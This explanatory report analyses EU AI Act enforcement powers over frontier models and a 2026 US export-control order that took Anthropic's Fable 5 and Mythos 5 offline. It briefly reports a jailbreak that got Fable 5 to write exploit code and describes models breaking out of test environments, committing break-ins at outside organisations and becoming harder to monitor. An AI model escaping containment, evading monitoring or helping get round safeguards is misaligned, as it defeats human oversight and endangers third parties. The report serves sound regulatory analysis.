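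The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that much work.

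Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude test, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and some models above the threshold may be harmless. The Commission can therefore add a smaller model to the class if its capabilities or impact match those of the larger ones, and it must revise the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

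Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The extra time does not apply to the newest models, which are usually the most capable.

### What providers must record and report

The AI Office should first hear of a very large model through a notification. Article 52, in AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the 10^25 training-compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The model may still be in training. The provider has to show that the model meets the threshold, but doesn't have to describe what the model can do.

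Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they carry systemic risk. The technical documentation would be the most useful in an investigation because it covers how the provider trained and tested the model, but the AI Office normally has to ask for it.

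Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the models and their hardware against intruders; and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that finds a jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm probably has no serious incident to report. It still has to deal with the risk, but the Act does not clearly require it to tell the AI Office. If criminals then use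 the jailbreak to shut down a power station, the company has to report it. To learn about near misses, the office depends largely on voluntary reports, tips and its own questions.

### From conversation to formal demand

The table lists the four steps an investigation can go through. The last three come from the European Commission's online texts of Articles 90, 91 and 92.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | What the document must state | What the provider must hand over |
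|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Any question about compliance | AI Office | Nothing prescribed | Nothing; it chooses what to offer |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions | The panel | The provider's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons | Nothing yet |
| Information request | The Commission needs information to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its work | Commission | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | Its documentation and any further information the Commission needs and specifies |
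| Evaluation | Information from the provider is insufficient to assess compliance, or a systemic risk needs investigating | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states; the Commission requests access | Legal basis, purpose and reasons, deadline, and the fines for refusing access | Access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code |

The steps do not have to come in this order. The office can send an information request without an alert or a dialogue, and most cases will probably never reach an evaluation.

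The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, a year before it could compel anyone. The European Commission says it still starts with them mainly because they let officials assess compliance and clear up questions while helping providers improve, and because most of the relevant providers have already signed a code of practice and are carrying it out. Dialogues also spare both sides the work of drafting and answering a legal demand. However, the provider decides what to reveal, a weakness that safety institutes also face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that in October 2026 the office sent the two companies formal requests about their models' break-ins at outside organisations after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

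The scientific panel gives outside researchers a way to start an investigation, by issuing a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* says the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. This protects providers from alerts based on one expert's hunch, but collecting 31 votes could delay an alert about a new jailbreak. If the panel needs evidence first, it can ask the Commission to send an information request on its behalf.

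An alert does not force the Commission to act. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*) describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the Board. The office also has less formal sources of information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

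A company commits a breach if it gives an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, such as one about how many customers had already found a jailbreak. This applies whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The request must specify the information sought, so officials have to know what to ask for.

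The office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. They covered topics including how providers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv also reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and only after that can it fine the company for not responding.

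### What testers can demand

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which was adopted on 20 July 2026 and came into force on 10 August, spells out what that phrase means.

Access may extend to the weights and the computers that host the model. Testers may be able to inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, and the provider must not impose limits that materially impede the test. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards because Anthropic agreed. The Commission could probably require access to a version without those safeguards if Anthropic's own staff can use one.

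The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logs that record what the testers do. These logs could let a provider see which questions worried officials and block those exact wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. But without them, the provider loses one way of noticing if someone steals or misuses the testers' access.

Providers could argue in court that the regulation exceeds the powers the Act gives the Commission, because the Act mentions source code but not weights. The Commission probably has the stronger argument, at least where a test cannot work without the weights, because the Act's wording is open-ended.

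The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list compiled from an open call, or hire through its ordinary procurement rules. It must consider shared ownership, management or staff when judging an expert's independence, as well as any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep the provider's information secure. The provider can object to an appointment if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

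These conditions could shrink an already small field of evaluators. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own small supervisory unit. Many people who can test such models well have probably worked with the companies that build them. The regulation requires the Commission to take recent contracts into account but does not automatically exclude everyone who has had one.

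Article 78, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, protects the information a provider hands over. Officials must respect trade secrets, including source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. They can also use it to build a case against the provider. H.R. 9363 would forbid US regulators to use what a company tells the US center in this way.

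### What signing the code of practice changes

The Act states its duties broadly, requiring a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for instance, without specifying how. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns those duties into more detailed commitments, including one on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the arrangements work. The signatory must describe these assignments in its written safety framework, so if a jailbreak went unrepaired for a month, officials could look up who should have dealt with it.

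Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. When Christoph wrote in May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had not. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, signatories may use the code to show that they meet their duties. Other companies must show this in another way that the Commission judges adequate. Christoph adds that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests, in greater detail.

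A company that signs therefore has less to explain, but signing does not limit the AI Office's powers. A provider is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a formal standard. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed when they received the October requests.

A more basic limit, which also affects companies outside the code, is that the evidence of compliance comes mostly from the companies themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. They are right that the duties depend on what companies declare. A company that understated its training computation could avoid the presumption of systemic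 risk, and officials would have little reason to look closely until something went wrong.

### How long an evaluation could take

The Act sets no standard length for any of the steps, so the delay depends on the deadlines officials choose and how quickly they work. Suppose the model in the imagined case is already public and the AI Office goes through every step. The process might take 11 weeks: two for dialogue, two for an information request, one to read the reply, two to consult the Board and draft the access decision, one to set up access, and three for the tests. OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models about 11 weeks after officials cleared GPT-5.6, so the office might finish testing a model just as its successor came out.

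If the model has systemic risk and the purpose is to investigate that risk, the office can evaluate the model without first showing that the provider's documents are inadequate. On the same assumptions, this faster route would take six weeks. The Commission can also set much shorter deadlines, as long as it takes into account the company's right to be heard. In the meantime, officials could presumably try the reported jailbreak through an ordinary account. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it has finished investigating.

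The duty to consult the Board could slow even this route. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 requires consultation but does not mention a meeting, so the office could presumably consult the members in writing. It would need to set up that procedure before an emergency.

Experience so far suggests that the process is slow. OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Commission sent its detailed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The requests concerned past incidents during testing, not a flaw that customers could exploit that day, so they are imperfect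 evidence of how fast the Commission would act in an emergency. But they show that requesting information and assessing the replies can take months.

Starting with dialogue makes the most sense when the provider wants to fix the problem. A willing company can finish a repair long before a formal evaluation could begin, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But if the company disputes the danger or stalls, customers can keep using the jailbreak while the talks continue. The office could limit that risk by sending an information request with a short deadline on the first day and continuing to talk while it waits for the answer, since the Act does not require the dialogue to finish first.

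Running both at once and checking the answers requires enough staff. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

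## How the EU AI Office can restrict a model and fine its provider

If the AI Office's tests confirm that a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to tell the provider to fix the model or take it off the EU market. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used either article, though it was reportedly preparing its first formal cases.

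### What the Commission can ask a provider to do

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". In the mildest kind, the Commission asks a provider to comply with the paperwork duties in Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires companies outside the EU to appoint a European representative. A missing document can be enough evidence. This request doesn't cover the safety duties in Article 55, so if a developer never tested its most capable model for cyberattacks, the Commission would have to use a stronger measure or a fine.

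The Commission can also request that a provider mitigate risks, such as by adding a new filter, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The provider's own account of a jailbreak is therefore not enough, even if it is complete and accurate. Officials must evaluate the model first, although they might need to do little more than repeat the jailbreak and gather evidence that it could cause large-scale harm.

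Finally, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 sets no specific evidence test for this. Read literally, it allows the Commission to seek a withdrawal without the evaluation it would need to ask for a filter. But EU courts require measures to be proportionate, and a withdrawal would probably be disproportionate if a filter would have solved the problem.

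A provider must comply with these "requests", because the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. The Act's preamble, in Springlex's copy, describes them as a way of enforcing the provider's obligations. A withdrawal request is in effect a halt order, but it covers only the EU market and does not stop internal use or training. The Commission cannot itself switch off a hosted model, and Article 93 does not give it the power to make internet companies block one.

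### How a promise becomes binding

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model has systemic risk and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without being found to have broken the law.

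In the imagined case, the company might offer to install a filter within five days and restrict cyber-related requests until outside testers had checked it. The Commission would get a quick repair without having to prove a breach, and the company would avoid a damaging public finding. A promise to keep the success rate of jailbreaks below a stated level, with regular outside tests, would be much more useful than a promise to block one jailbreak, which users might get around a week later by rephrasing the request.

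Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, officials can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures do not work, if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if they closed the case based on misleading information.

### What the Commission can fine, and how much

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for four things:

- breaching the relevant rules of the Act;
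- ignoring an information request, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is enough on its own for a fine, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, noted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

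The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. Christoph describes a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access, but the official text sets the same maximum for all four breaches.

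The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under the code of practice. So most fines would probably fall well below the maximum.

Even the maximum fine might not persuade a large company to withdraw a profitable model. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. Suppose the company with a turnover of €40 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and would lose all of them by withdrawing the model. Its lost sales would equal the €1.2 billion fine after about 55 days. If it expected a longer withdrawal and only one fine, it could lose less money by paying the fine and keeping the model on the market.

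The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing. A penalty that grew daily would put more pressure on the company, but the Act is unclear about whether the Commission can impose one. Article 101 mentions such penalties, which the EU calls "periodic penalty payments", in its rules on setting the amount, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the Commission's file. It can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

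### From the first report to withdrawal

Suppose criminals use the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers, and the provider reports the incident but refuses to fix the model. The times in the right-hand column are assumptions. The six weeks for testing are based on the faster evaluation route described earlier.

| Step | Legal time limit | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports the serious incident | "Without undue delay", with no number of days | 1 week |
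| AI Office investigates and tests the model | None; the Commission sets the deadlines | 6 weeks |
| Structured dialogue | None, and the office may skip it | 2 weeks |
| Provider comments on the planned withdrawal | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent | 2 weeks |
| Provider withdraws the model | None; the Commission sets the date | 1 week |
| Provider replies to preliminary findings on a fine | At least 21 days | After the withdrawal |
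| Commission imposes the fine | Within five years of the end of the breach; investigative steps restart the clock | After the withdrawal |

The 10 working days come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 94 of the AI Act extends that regulation's procedural rights to model providers.

The model would leave the market after 12 weeks. Two of those weeks are for the provider to exercise its right to be heard, and most of the rest depend on how quickly officials work. They have no deadline for deciding on withdrawal. The provider could challenge the withdrawal in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties it would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

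### Whether the Commission can act faster

Twelve weeks is far too long to leave a working cyberattack tool on sale. In June, the US export-control order took two models offline within hours. Article 93 has no emergency clause, but the Commission's procedural regulation does. The Commission may order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation expressly allows it to keep a model off the market.

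The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach. A model can be dangerous even if its provider hasn't breached any rule. A company might have tested its model properly, found the jailbreak late and reported it the same day. If it then stalled, the Commission could argue that it was breaching its duty to reduce systemic risk, but that argument would be weaker if the company was working hard on a repair, even though customers would be in just as much danger.

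A court could also strike down the clause. The Act allowed the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, but a provider could argue that an emergency ban is a new power that only legislators can create. Online platforms cannot make this argument, because the EU law that governs them, the Digital Services Act, itself provides for interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek a withdrawal and that the regulation only makes the process faster.

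A safer course than an interim order might be an ordinary withdrawal request under Article 93, using the exception that lets officials skip the 10-day hearing in urgent cases. The request would be based directly on the Act, and Article 101 clearly allows a fine for ignoring it but does not mention interim orders.

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

The extra time for models released before August 2025 also limits emergency action. Providers of these models are not bound by the duties until 2 August 2027. Before then, the Commission would struggle to show a breach, so an interim measure would be hard to justify even if the model could be jailbroken.

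The Digital Omnibus, a law meant partly to simplify the EU's AI rules, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm WSGR explains that it delayed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

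The Omnibus also made the AI Office "exclusively competent" to supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT fits the first description, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The office's sole authority should prevent arguments with national regulators over whether a danger lies in the product or the model, but it also gives the office more work.

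### What has happened since August 2026

When the AI Office's powers began, it already faced a serious case, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An official quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, and that the Commission would consider a more formal follow-up.

The first requests, on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv.

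On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission knew about RubyGems anyway and was in contact with OpenAI, but officials may never hear of other incidents if companies can decide which ones are too minor to report.

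Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October. That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that officials had asked leading providers whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

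Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc. By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluations, requests to change or withdraw a model, or fines.

The proceedings might fail because the Act exempts research. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A court would have to decide how that duty fits with the research exemption.

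Four months without a fine is not unusual. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the limit for AI models.

### Whether the powers work without being used

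Some doubt that the Commission will risk a serious conflict with Washington. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response. Withdrawing a leading American model could provoke a stronger reaction. Trade pressure may make officials more cautious, but they fined Google despite months of growing criticism from the administration over EU digital rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

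Staffing may be a bigger constraint. In June the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. The unit could have enough people for a few rounds of questions, but two contested cases against companies with large legal teams would take up much of its time, and it would still have to watch every new release.

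The companies changed some of their behaviour before the Commission had fined anyone. In June, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos with the EU after months of requests, less than two months before the powers took effect. In August, OpenAI said it was publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Anthropic also announced that it would watermark text from future models, but this was in response to the Act's transparency rules, which are separate from the powers over dangerous models.

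The timing suggests that the approaching deadline helped, at least with Mythos, but Anthropic may have had other reasons to cooperate. The threat did not work on every company. According to Euractiv, the Commission sent its copyright requests to companies that had failed to publish a training summary or had ignored its informal questions, even though answering would have taken little effort. Withdrawing a successful model would hurt a provider far more, and European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it too. The Commission is therefore likely to try binding commitments first and keep withdrawal for a provider that refuses to make them or breaks them.

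## The US export-control order that took two models offline

The European Commission has yet to withdraw an AI model, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped two in one evening with a letter. The department had no law on dangerous AI models, so it used export-control law. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were legal.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release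 and had approved it.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

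Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what followed. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

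These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have been willing to repair the model but unwilling to withdraw it first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived that evening. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia would get hold of the models, but did not describe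 the jailbreak or explain how it created that risk.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was American. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that customers typically open an account with an email address and a registration form that does not ask for nationality. Anthropic can estimate where a customer's computer is, but common software can disguise its location.

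Even a perfect location check would not have ensured compliance, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Taken literally, "any destination" might also have covered an American using Fable 5 on holiday in Paris.

A full shutdown was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that night. If it had tried to screen its hundreds of millions of users, it would almost certainly have let some barred ones through, risking a penalty each time. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have built a system for customers to prove their citizenship. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown might also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made American customers feel the effects of the order.

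### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. If that is right, the danger was serious. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

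Anthropic described something much less serious in its statement on the day of the order. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend computer systems. It also said the flaws were minor and already known.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also tried eight other models on the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Since Kimi could do it too, restricting Fable 5 could not have kept that particular ability from the Chinese military.

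The comparison is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have achieved by taking the technique further. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions.

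The government has not published tests of its own to compare with Anthropic's. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named the US center, S&P Global (2026) reported. But Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

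That is the company's description of the center's view, and outsiders have little chance to check it while the center's public reports are paused. If the description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order. Officials may have had classified evidence of something worse, but on the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's.

### How the models came back

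Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. According to Bove, the government had cleared more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

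Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who received Mythos 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He referred to the risks the models "now" presented, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. The general public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

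By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an AI filter on requests and answers. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

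Anthropic made four commitments alongside the relaunch:

- to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

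It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale has four measures: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials and the company would still have argued in June, but they would have been addressing the same questions.

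### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually controls an export by publishing a rule that names the item and the destinations.

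An "is informed" letter is faster and private. The bureau writes to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a named item. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was new.

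Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was section 744.22 of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The named services include Russia's GRU.

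This provision fits the fear that Chinese or Russian military hackers will use Fable 5, but it is a much weaker basis for restricting a French hospital or a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require licences worldwide. Officials must also review licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope of getting a licence through the procedure set out in the letter.

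The other provision was section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the government impose interim controls, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. But those controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

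In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. His position is reasonable under section 744.22, which mentions no such review, but weak under section 4817 unless the government had already identified the technology.

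### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports. These include sending items out of the country and "deemed exports" within it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California counts as exporting it to China. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

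A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not a copy of the model, so lawyers have argued over whether the export is the weights, the answer or the use of the model.

Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. A control on the weights would not have applied to Fable 5's customers anyway. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed for the repair.

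The models' answers are a more promising target for export controls. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and those items can include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a foreign user, that answer might be a controlled export. Controlling answers on this basis would match the danger fairly well, because harmless ones such as recipes would not be covered. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. To justify a complete ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

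To restrict all ordinary customers, the government needed the broadest theory, that merely using the model is an export. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken nearly the opposite view of cloud software. In 2009 it decided that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its regulations. In 2014 a company asked it about an online store whose customers use software on the seller's computers without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). The bureau answered that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export the software to that person, according to DeButts (2014).

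The definition of "release" also weakens the government's case. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an exchange. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code.

The government's best reply is probably that a customer with enough access can gradually copy much of what makes a model valuable through distillation, in which a rival developer asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

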